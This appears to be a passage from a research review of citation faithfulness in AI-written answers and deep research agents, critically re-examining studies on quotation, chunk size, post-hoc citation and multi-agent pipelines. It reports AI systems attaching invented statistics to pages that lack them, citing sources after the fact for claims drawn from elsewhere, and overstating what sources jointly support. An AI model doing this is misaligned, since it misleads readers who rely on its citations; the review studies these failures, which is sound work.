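Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex tool added citations afterward. The other was Google's Gemini in August and September 2024, with citations from its "double-check response" button. The 480 queries were a mix of real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, two-step questions like the one about the film directors, and medical questions from consumers. Thirty-one raters assessed the answers.

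Perceived utility rose as the writing became freer, and much of the gain was already present in entailed answers. When a quoted answer received less than the top utility rating, the paraphrased version received the top rating in 65% of cases and the entailed version in 90%. Worledge and colleagues report an overall increase of as much as 200% from lists of passages to the freest answers. Because their raters used a scale from 1 to 3, a 200% increase would require the average to rise from the lowest possible score to the highest. The percentage may therefore refer to a rescaled score, so the order of the systems is more reliable than the size of the gap.

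Quotation failed for different reasons on different tasks. On the two-step questions, about half of the weak quoted answers listed the premises but never drew the conclusion. On the medical questions, 80% of the weak quoted answers were too wordy. The quoted answer on how often to check blood sugar strings together nine quotes, several about how the testing device works, while the entailed version condenses them into four sentences. In the explanations for children, the usual problem was style. The sources on the Episcopal Church describe a "bicameral General Convention", while the entailed version describes the church as a big team that makes decisions together.

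That last example also shows how simplifying can add a claim. The entailed version for the child ends with the claim that the members work together to make sure everyone agrees. The quote it cites mentions only an emphasis on shared authority, and people can share authority while disagreeing a good deal.

Such slips were uncommon. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all versions built from the shared quotes, under the lenient rule described earlier. In the samples that Worledge and colleagues examined for errors, 3 of 1,383 citations were wrong in quoted answers and 23 of 998 in entailed answers, compared with 34 of 193 for GPT-4 with post-hoc citations and 28 of 244 for Gemini. Most of the errors in these last two systems came from matching keywords. For example, one answer about the plain English writing style cited a page on the house style of the International Organization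 for Standardization.

Coverage varied much more. The next table is calculated from the paper's counts of sentences not fully supported by their citations. The rows don't quite add up to 100% because some sentences had only irrelevant citations.

| System | Full support | No citation | Partial support | Citations per cited sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted | 90% | 7% | 3% | 1.19 |
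| Paraphrased | 89% | 3% | 7% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 85% | 3% | 10% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 10% | 12% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with post-hoc citations | 43% | 38% | 12% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 17% | 70% | 9% | 1.00 |

(The headline coverage figures are 43.4% for GPT-4 with post-hoc citations and 15.0% for Gemini. They leave out sentences that need no citation.)

Worledge and colleagues describe the whole column as a decline in coverage with abstraction, but freer rewriting accounts for only a small part of the gap between 90% and 17%. Coverage fell by about 5 points between the quoted and the entailed answers, which differ only in the rewriting. It fell by another 9 in the abstractive answers, which is true almost by definition, since the prompt asked GPT-4 to add information that the quotes did not contain. The largest drop among the GPT-4 systems, from 76% to 43%, came when the model answered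 from memory and a tool then searched for support. The other versions selected their quotes before writing, an approach known as "attribute first, then generate". Gemini's feature offered at most one citation per sentence and left most sentences without any, so its score mainly reflects the product's design.

The remaining failures are harder to see in the entailed answers. When a sentence in a quoted answer lacked support, it usually had no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In the entailed answers, the typical failure was a sentence with relevant citations that supported only part of it, like the film answer with its missing fourth quote. A reader discovers this gap only after checking every citation in the sentence. Such sentences made up 3% of the quoted answers and 10% of the entailed ones.

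### How long a sentence takes to check

Worledge and colleagues divided the time each rater took to verify a sentence by that rater's average for quoted sentences, so that they could compare slow and fast readers. Paraphrasing alone raised the time by over 40%, even though a paraphrase should contain the same information as the quotes. Sentences from GPT-4 with post-hoc citations took up to three times as long to verify as quoted ones.

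Citation count doesn't fully explain why raters took longer over abstractive sentences, which tend to carry more citations. Gemini's cited sentences had one citation each, yet raters took longer over them than over any of the versions built from the shared quotes. The delay also persisted among fully supported sentences, so unsupported sentences don't account for all of it. The reader has to work out whether two different wordings mean the same thing, which takes time even when they do.

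The advantage of quotation depends on a guarantee that every quotation matches its source word for word. Raters were told they could trust this because software had already checked it. Readers of a product without such a check would have to compare the wording themselves.

The penalty is also smaller for whole answers than for single sentences, because entailed answers average 33 words and quoted ones 57, which leaves raters less to check. Depending on the type of question, raters took about as long to check a complete entailed answer as a quoted one, or longer. Paraphrased answers had both disadvantages, since they were as long as quoted ones and had no quotation marks to guide the reader.

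All seven systems date from 2024, so the precision and coverage figures describe models that are now several generations old. The timing results are probably less outdated because they depend on human reading, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with current models.

### Inference from one document and from several

A newer experiment separates drawing an inference from combining documents, which rewriting tends to mix together. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, gave 18 models questions that each came with 20 documents. For each question, the researchers knew the right answer and the documents needed to support it. They scored citations only on questions a model answered correctly, because citations can't correct a wrong answer. The score is the share of the necessary documents that the model cited, with a cap on the number of citations so that citing every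 document doesn't help.

| Link between answer and evidence | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One document states the answer | 99.6% | 100% |
| One document implies a yes or no | 99.3% | 100% |
| Facts from invented news articles, combined | 61.6% | 93.8% |
| Chain of two to four facts from Wikipedia | 54.3% | 87.0% |

In the second row, the model has to infer the answer, because a "yes" never appears in the document as such, yet citations were as good as when the model could copy the answer. They got worse only when the answer depended on more than one document. For example, a question might ask when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, and another establishes that Kinshasa is the capital. The date appears in the first document, so a model can easily cite it and omit the second.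 Models tended to cite too few documents on these questions, which is the same mistake as in the film answer.

Some of the missing citations may be for facts the model learned in training. Buchmann and Gurevych require citations for these too, since the reader may not know them. Such omissions could be one reason GPT-5.2 did better on the invented news, which can't have been in its training data, although those questions also need fewer documents on average.

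Synthesis therefore does lose some provenance here, but the loss shrinks quickly as models improve. Llama-3.1-8B left out almost half of the necessary documents on the Wikipedia chains, and GPT-5.2 left out 13%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with stronger models. The loss looks more like a defect that developers are gradually fixing than an unavoidable result of combining sources. However, the answers in this benchmark are only a few words long, and a model has many more chances to omit a source when it writes a paragraph that combines a dozen pages.

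### The size of the cited passage

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Many benchmarks require citations to single sentences because short passages are easier to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this requirement affects citation quality.

One study split each document into numbered chunks of *k* consecutive sentences, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and asked models to cite chunk numbers as they wrote. The model always saw the complete document, so *k* changed only the units it could cite. Four open models, with 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters, answered 585 queries about long documents. A fifth model judged the roughly 61,000 statements they produced, and in a check of 200 statements it agreed with human judgments 81% of the time.

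Larger chunks bring more text with them, which could make a citation look better simply because it covers more. Wang and colleagues therefore defined the citation volume of a statement as

*V* = number of cited chunks × *k*

and compared chunk sizes only among statements with similar volumes. Three single sentences and one three-sentence chunk both have a volume of 3. Their main score, citation F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is high only if both are.

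Citation F1 was lowest for single sentences or pairs and usually highest for chunks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. For the 70-billion-parameter model at volumes of 16 to 31, it rose from 0.40 with two-sentence chunks to 0.68 with four-sentence chunks, although the model cited an average of 19 sentences in both cases. Across all models and volumes, moving from the finest chunks to the best size raised the score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to single sentences often containing too little to support a claim. For example, one sentence names a person, the next refers to him as "he", and a third states the family relationship that the question was about. Citing only the sentence with the name directs the reader to the right part of the source but doesn't support the claim.

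The best chunk size depended on the task. It was four sentences for questions that link two distant facts and sixteen for summaries of government reports. Chunk size can also reverse the ranking of models. The smallest model scored above the 70- and 120-billion-parameter models with two-sentence chunks but below both with four-sentence chunks.

The measured effect may be inflated, because precision here counts a chunk as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant, which favors large chunks. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and three of them bear on the claim. Precision is 3/8 if the sentences are cited separately, but 2/2 if they are cited as two chunks of four, each with at least one relevant sentence. If the eight sentences together fully support the claim, chunking raises F1 from 0.55 to 1, even though the reader sees the same text.

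Wang and colleagues reply that coverage doesn't have this bias, because the judge assesses all the cited text together, and that coverage still doesn't rise steadily with chunk size. It peaked below the largest available size in 15 of 16 combinations of model and volume. This is good evidence that very large chunks do harm, but weaker evidence that small ones do, since most of the improvement from small to medium chunks came from precision. In one volume range, the largest model's precision rose from 0.31 to 0.85 as chunks grew from two sentences to sixteen. However, coverage for the two largest models peaked at eight sentences in the same range, which the arithmetic above can't explain, so some of the gain is real.

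The volume control has a weakness too, because it compares different statements. At volumes of 8 to 15, the 70-billion-parameter model produced 1,077 statements with eight-sentence chunks, nearly all of them citing a single chunk. With single-sentence chunks, it produced only 339 statements at those volumes, citing about ten sentences each, and another 1,253 that cited two or three. The model may well cite ten separate sentences when evidence is hard to find, so the 339 statements could be the harder claims. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cite exactly one sentence, which are the best case for fine citations.

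Wang and colleagues avoided this selection in a simpler test. They chose the best chunk size for each type of task on half of the queries and applied it to the other half, without sorting by volume. Citation F1 was 23% higher on average than with single sentences. The test still uses the lenient precision rule, but a gain of this size is easier to believe than one of 97%.

Some of this improvement may only shift work from the model to the reader. If a claim rests on one sentence and the citation points to a block of eight, the reader still has to find that sentence. Wang and colleagues answer that in practice the alternative to a block is often many scattered sentences. At volumes of 8 to 15, models restricted to single sentences cited about nine of them, spread through the document, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant. One continuous paragraph is probably easier to check, but they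 didn't time any readers, and they call the question open. Their impression from labeling the 200 statements was that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with sixteen or more, most of the effort went into finding the relevant part.

Models seem to be better at finding the right document than the right passage within it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models to name a document after every claim and quote the supporting passage from it. On biomedical questions, one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for choosing the right documents and 6 for choosing the right passages. The passage score measures overlap with a reference passage, so it also penalizes a model that quotes different but equally good evidence. A model could instead cite a paragraph,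 and software could highlight the sentence most likely to support the claim, which might spare the reader the search. Only an experiment like Worledge and colleagues' could show whether this would save time.

### Citing during or after writing

The poor results for post-hoc citations in 2024 came from a system that answered from memory and then searched the web for support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterward on more equal terms, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly all methods and four datasets with reference citations. It recommends post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses.

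Much of their case rests on the most advanced method of each kind, but these methods differ in more than timing. For example, one has the model reason step by step before citing, while the other retrieves evidence and checks each citation in several rounds. The plain retrieval versions are the most closely matched. In the table below, F1 combines citation precision with the share of reference citations that the system found. The last two columns show the share of reference sources that appear in the response. Saxena and colleagues call this coverage, but it differs from citation coverage as defined earlier.

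| Dataset | F1, citing during writing | F1, citing afterwards | Reference sources present, during | Reference sources present, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions (ALCE) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Post-hoc citation found more of the reference sources than citing during writing did on every dataset. Citing during writing had a clearly higher F1 on two datasets, and the two methods nearly tied on the other two. A system that adds citations after writing can search for each statement separately, which helps it find more sources, but it can also attach more that don't belong.

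Two human raters preferred the post-hoc methods. They found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of the others. They found citations that were made up or pointed outside the reference collection in 37% of post-hoc answers and 41% of the others. These figures are averages over all the methods in each group, including those without retrieval.

Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet one method scored 75% on one and 32% on the other on the same dataset. On the open questions, post-hoc citation had an F1 of 88% without retrieval and 34% with it. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that retrieval is the main driver of quality, and it suggests that the two versions were not doing quite the same task. With one small model and results this uneven, the experiment supports the modest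 claim that post-hoc citation need not be as bad as it was in the 2024 comparison if the system searches a suitable collection.

### Whether having to cite makes answers worse

If citing sources made a model's answers worse, developers would have to choose between good answers and traceable ones. The best way to test this is to train or run the same model with and without citations. *SelfCite* (2025), which presents a method for improving citations without human labels, compares models trained to answer questions with citations to models trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. Their answers were about equally correct, and further training to improve the citations made little difference to correctness. But in one setup, where an ordinary Llama model learned to cite from automatically generated examples, its answers became slightly less correct.

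The chunk-size experiment also suggests that citation quality can change substantially with little change in correctness. When Wang and colleagues moved each model from single-sentence chunks to the size that gave the best citations overall, citation F1 rose by 18% to 59%, while answer correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Restricting the wording to quotations did make answers less useful in Worledge and colleagues' experiment, but that is a much stricter requirement than adding a citation.

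A comparison that asks for citations without checking that the model supplies them can make citing look more harmful to performance than it is. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that their models often omitted citations on yes/no questions. This inflated the baseline's scores, and its advantage disappeared once they enforced citing.

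## Audits of research agents that draw on many sources

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote short answers from documents it hadn't chosen. A deep research agent finds its own sources, often dozens of them, and writes several pages synthesizing them. If synthesis makes attribution less faithful in any setting, the effect should be visible in this one.

### How material travels from a web page to the report

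The simplest research agent is one model with three tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines this design formally. A search tool returns the title, address and a short excerpt (snippet) of each top result, a fetch tool returns the full text of one page, and a stop tool ends the search. The model then writes a report from what it has gathered, and the design does not require it to open a page before citing it.

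Larger systems divide the work among several models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems that share the same basic roles. A searcher queries the web and condenses the results into snippets or summaries. A researcher uses that material to write notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the tasks and later combines the notes into the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone because each model mostly reads what the previous one wrote.

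A citation can disappear at any of these handovers. A researcher may merge several pages into one sentence and cite only some of them. The orchestrator in AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, may also take claims from an outline that has no citations by design. In MS-Agent, from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, the notes have internal codes, and the final report sometimes cites a code instead of a web page. The code identifies a real source inside the system, but a reader can't use it to find that source.

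Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 commercial design that adds citations last. Subagents search in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent, which synthesizes them. A separate citation agent then receives the report and the collected documents and decides where citations belong. The citations are therefore post hoc, but the agent doesn't have to search for new support.

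### Working links and unsupported claims

Most readers check a citation by seeing whether the link opens and whether the page looks relevant. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how much that tells them. They gave 14 models web search and a set of research questions, split each report into sentences, and paired every sentence with the pages it cited. Each pair then went through three checks:

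- whether the link works;
- whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, according to a judging model;
- whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, again according to a judging model.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
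| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models did worse, and produced a cited report for fewer than half of the questions. A working link to a relevant page is therefore poor evidence that the page supports the claim.

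The ranking is odd, though. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat nearly every other model. The score may depend on how a model lays out its citations as well as on how accurate they are. The samples are also smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues drew on. The share of questions on which a model produced a cited report takes values such as 83.3% and 16.7%, which are impossible with 130 questions, and all 14 reported shares are consistent with 30.

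*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit that used a different method, found a similar range, with 40% to 80% of citations accurate depending on the system. The audit excluded the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not open, so broken links don't explain the low figures. Its judging model's verdicts on whether sources supported claims had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

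### Support falls as agents search more

The result from Onweller and colleagues that bears most directly on synthesis comes from varying how much an agent may search. They capped the number of tool calls at seven levels and measured the share of supported claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
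| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload, meaning they still find good pages but mix up facts as the pages accumulate. If they are right, the trade-off between synthesis and faithful attribution gets worse as the number of sources grows.

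The scores fell less steadily than this explanation suggests. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed after 50 calls. GPT-5.4 also scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is higher than any of its scores in the depth test with more than two calls, so something other than depth must matter a good deal.

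Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations each percentage is based on, but the percentages suggest small numbers. Claude's results at 10, 50 and 70 calls are exactly what 39, 49 and 47 citations (or multiples of these) could give. Its 80% at two calls could be four out of five, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, so the starting points of both curves may be quite uncertain.

A bigger problem is that two of the scoring rules penalize long, synthesized text even when its citations are good. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If an agent writes three sentences of background, then a fourth with a figure and an accurate citation, the software tests all four against the cited page, and the paragraph may score 25%.

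The software also tests each cited page separately. With all four quotes restored, the film answer has complete support, but no single quote supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge would reject all four citations. The formula from the 2023 search engine audit gives credit for partial support in this case, but Onweller and colleagues' score doesn't. If deeper searches lead to longer passages and more sentences that combine pages, their score will fall even if the agent cites as carefully as before.

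The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures, which could matter a lot if it received only part of each page. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, about two printed pages, for the relevance check. They mention no such cut for the support check, but their outline of the procedure passes the same stored text to both. If that text was cut, a page could easily pass as relevant even though the sentence supporting the claim was missing. Testers of *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in manuscripts, reported this kind of problem. The tool sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled article and then marked the claim "Not Supported".

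Report length is another possible explanation for a fall in citation support. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a comparison of ten agents, the number of pages an agent read correlated with the length of its report (0.44 within tasks), and the data could not separate their effects. Agents that search more can still produce better reports overall. *LifeSearch* (2026) found that across 12 systems, those that interacted more with their tools had higher overall scores (a rank correlation of 0.76). Those scores reward complete answers, so they could rise even if citation support fell.

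Onweller and colleagues work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that earns some of its revenue from checking documents but has no model in the comparison. The scoring rules are a more serious concern than this affiliation. The audit shows that many sentences in these reports lacked support from the individual pages cited for them, but not that combining sources caused this, because the experiment varied the search budget without holding the rest of the report constant. A much better test would compare sentences that cite one page with sentences that cite several, at each search budget.

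### Which component makes the mistake

Hirsch and colleagues come closer to such a test because they check each component of an agent against the text that component received. They also avoid some of the measurement problems by using the documents the system retrieved, rather than downloading the pages again, and by letting several passages together support a sentence.

For each sentence that needs a citation, a judging model first collects every passage in the component's input that supports it. If all these passages together don't fully support the sentence, it counts as a hallucination. Otherwise the test discards the passages that had no citation and checks whether the rest are still enough. It then looks at the citations on the sentence itself, keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites, and checks support once more. A sentence can fail at four points:

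| Error | What went wrong | Example from AI-Q's orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The input does not fully support the sentence | A sentence about a Japanese study of food safety adds points that are missing from the notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence needs a passage that had no citation | A claim about models for managing investments comes from an uncited part of a note |
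| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | A note cites Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the report drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence omits a source it needs | Figures on central bank reserves come from one World Bank document, and the report cites another |

Some of the points added in the food safety sentence do appear on the cited page, but not in anything the orchestrator had read. They probably came from the model's training data, so the citation looks like post-rationalization.

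Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per component for each question. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses one small open model for every role.

| System and component | Model | Main input | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q searcher, snippets | Tavily search service | One document | 3.8% |
| AI-Q searcher, summaries | Tavily search service | Up to three documents | 62.0% |
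| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Snippets and summaries | 70.8% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Notes and outline | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | One document | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent searcher, summaries | GPT-5 nano | One document | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | Several summaries and excerpts | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | Notes | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | The reporter's draft and other notes | 16.8% |
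| TrajectoryKit searcher, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | One document | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Several documents | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Notes and summaries | 92.5% |

Components that condense a single document made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. Every component that combined several inputs did worse, and AI-Q's summaries of several documents had errors in 62.0% of sentences. A commercial search service writes those summaries from its top three results, so this figure is weak evidence about Nvidia's own design.

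The components also use models of very different strength, and Hirsch and colleagues think this explains much of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. In TrajectoryKit, the same model had an error rate of 14.9% on single pages, 50.0% as a researcher and 92.5% as an orchestrator. In MS-Agent, the weaker GPT-5 nano made almost no errors when summarizing one page, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made errors in nearly half of its sentences when it combined several. A summary of one page can't lose a citation because its source is obvious, but this doesn't explain the gap, since hallucinations made up 92% of the MS-Agent researcher's errors, or about 43% of all its sentences.

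Combining documents therefore seems hard in itself, at least for small models. Stronger models handled it better. About 56% of sentences from AI-Q's researcher were hallucinations, compared with about 10% from its orchestrator, which runs on GPT-5.2. This fits Buchmann and Gurevych's finding that better models omit fewer of the documents an answer depends on.

### From component errors to the final report

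Citation coverage of the finished reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. To find where each failure began, Hirsch and colleagues first tested the sentence at the orchestrator. If it passed there, they tested the component that had supplied the supporting passage, and kept working backward until they found an error or reached an original document.

In AI-Q, 200 of about 236 errors (84.7%) began at the orchestrator. The order of testing inflates this share somewhat, because when both the researcher and the orchestrator mishandled a claim, the search stopped at the orchestrator and never reached the researcher's mistake. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than content. For those sentences, the orchestrator had supporting text in its input, but it dropped the citation, kept only part of it, or relied on text that had no citation.

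Other errors begin in the search step and reach the final report. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a claim that a new office of the United States Space Force would feed tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. The later steps were faithful to their input. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the web addresses that had come with the summary, and the orchestrator then reported "plans to integrate tracking data", with links to three real articles on the subject.

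A general quality score may not reveal citation problems. TrajectoryKit's reports had almost no usable citations, often because the orchestrator attached invented statistics to pages that didn't contain them, yet they scored about as well as MS-Agent's on overall quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also warns that a report's quality score may not match the quality of its individual citations.

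Twenty questions per system is a small sample, and the automatic test's labels matched the final human label on only 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. Errors of that size could explain a difference of a few points between components, but hardly the difference between 0.9% and 46.6%.

### Two cheap repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two separate fixes for AI-Q. In the first, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations. In the second, they removed the researcher's synthesized notes from the orchestrator's input and left only the snippets from the pages those notes cited.

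| Version of AI-Q | Citation coverage | Citation precision | Report quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets replace notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised coverage by about 5 percentage points on 50 questions. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The two gains also don't really confirm each other, because both were compared with the same baseline. The instruction seems to have replaced some errors with others. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%.

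The snippet experiment is the more relevant of the two to the trade-off, because it removed a whole layer of synthesis and the reports were about as good. The orchestrator still had to combine dozens of sources, but it could work from extracts that each came from a single page. At least in this system, the synthesis that damaged provenance could be removed without losing the synthesis that readers wanted.

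### How much of each source the model sees

A model that sees only a short snippet of a page may fill in the rest. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks came from a recent research paper, with its title and abstract as the question and the papers it cited as the reference sources. The model saw the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. In one condition it received the reference sources, and in the other it used whatever its search tool found.

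With 400 characters per source, the cited source supported 37% of cited claims when the model had the reference papers and 45% when it used search results. With 1,500 characters, both figures rose to 58%, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. A second automatic judge also found a clear rise, to 65% with the reference papers and 61% with search results.

Support improved while the number of sources the model had to combine stayed the same, so some unsupported citations come from giving the model too little of each source, not too many sources. Overload could still contribute in larger agents, perhaps because each additional page leaves less room for the others. However, the first 400 characters of a paper often end partway through the abstract, so the gain may mostly reflect the value of reading a whole abstract. Chaganti also used one small model with one random seed,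 and over half of the sentences in every condition had no citation and so were not scored.

In the search condition, the model cited about 40% of the reference papers however much of each paper's text it saw, because the search tool found only 43% of them. In a separate test with short reports, deleting weak claims, rewriting them or changing their citations after the report was written raised support from 44% to between 66% and 69%, but lowered the share of reference papers cited from 39% to between 27% and 30%.

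### Audits of newer agents

The models in these audits date from early 2026 or before. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers later ones. It scored nine research agents on 40 questions, with separate scores out of 100 for evidence and synthesis. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 for evidence and 74 for synthesis, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70 and 58, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46 and 28. Across all nine agents, the evidence and synthesis rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In the 2023 search engine audit, by contrast, more precise citations were associated with less useful answers.

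This is some evidence against a trade-off that accounts for most of the differences between products. But strong systems tend to be better at everything, and one model judged both qualities, so a good general impression could have raised both scores. The evidence score also covers the quality of the sources and is not the percentage of citations that are supported. When people compared pairs of reports, the automatic preference matched theirs on evidence only 59% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of the five qualities.

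Checking citations one by one can also miss a failure that only synthesis produces. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it smoothing: an agent draws a conclusion from several sources that is more decisive or more general than they jointly support. One agent's report concluded that a token-based way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. A paper it cited does report that people preferred the token-based model's images, but a table in the same paper shows that model scoring lower than a version of Stable Diffusion on a standard test. A reader who checks the citation will find support and may never see the table.

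To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues had one model search all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the largest of their four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the same claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

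Within a given system, reports that cited more documents did not smooth more (the correlation was 0.03). If volume were the main cause, the correlation should have been higher. Singha Roy and colleagues found that the agents opened few of the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, near the lower end of Chaganti's range.

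They then had both models write the reports again from the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with or without instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
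| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change did much alone, but together they removed more than half of the smoothing. The instructions matched what the judge rewarded, so part of the improvement could be more hedging. The new reports were also 30% to 40% longer.

In at least one case, the new claim was more accurate as well as more cautious. The question was how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The original report recommended soft protection for important parameters and advised against freezing them permanently, although its sources included evidence that freezing can work. The report written with the full documents and the instructions recommended protecting the parameters and listed freezing and soft constraints as two of the ways to do so. That conclusion still combines three documents and cites all of them.

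## Tests of whether the cited source shaped the answer

Audits like these can't detect post-rationalization. To find out whether a cited page shaped the answer, an experimenter has to change the model's context or internals and see what happens to the answer or its citations.

### Planting the model's own words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues, whose definition of citation faithfulness requires the document to have had a causal effect on the statement, devised a planting probe that works in three steps:

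1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The altered passage is unrelated to the statement except for the pasted words. If the model moves its citation to that passage, it seems to choose citations by matching words.

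The probe used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The planted words were short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the words were added to a random passage, 55% when they were added to a passage it had cited for something else, and 57% when they were added to a passage it had identified as relevant but not cited.

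The 57% became the best-known figure, but the percentages leave out the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. If every rerun is counted, 12% falls to just under 9%, and 57% falls to between 36% and 40%. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement. Wallat and colleagues don't mention excluding cases where the model kept its original citation and added one to the altered passage, which would be a lesser fault than switching.

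### A control for the planting probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence the model wrote and added them to the end of another passage. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation.

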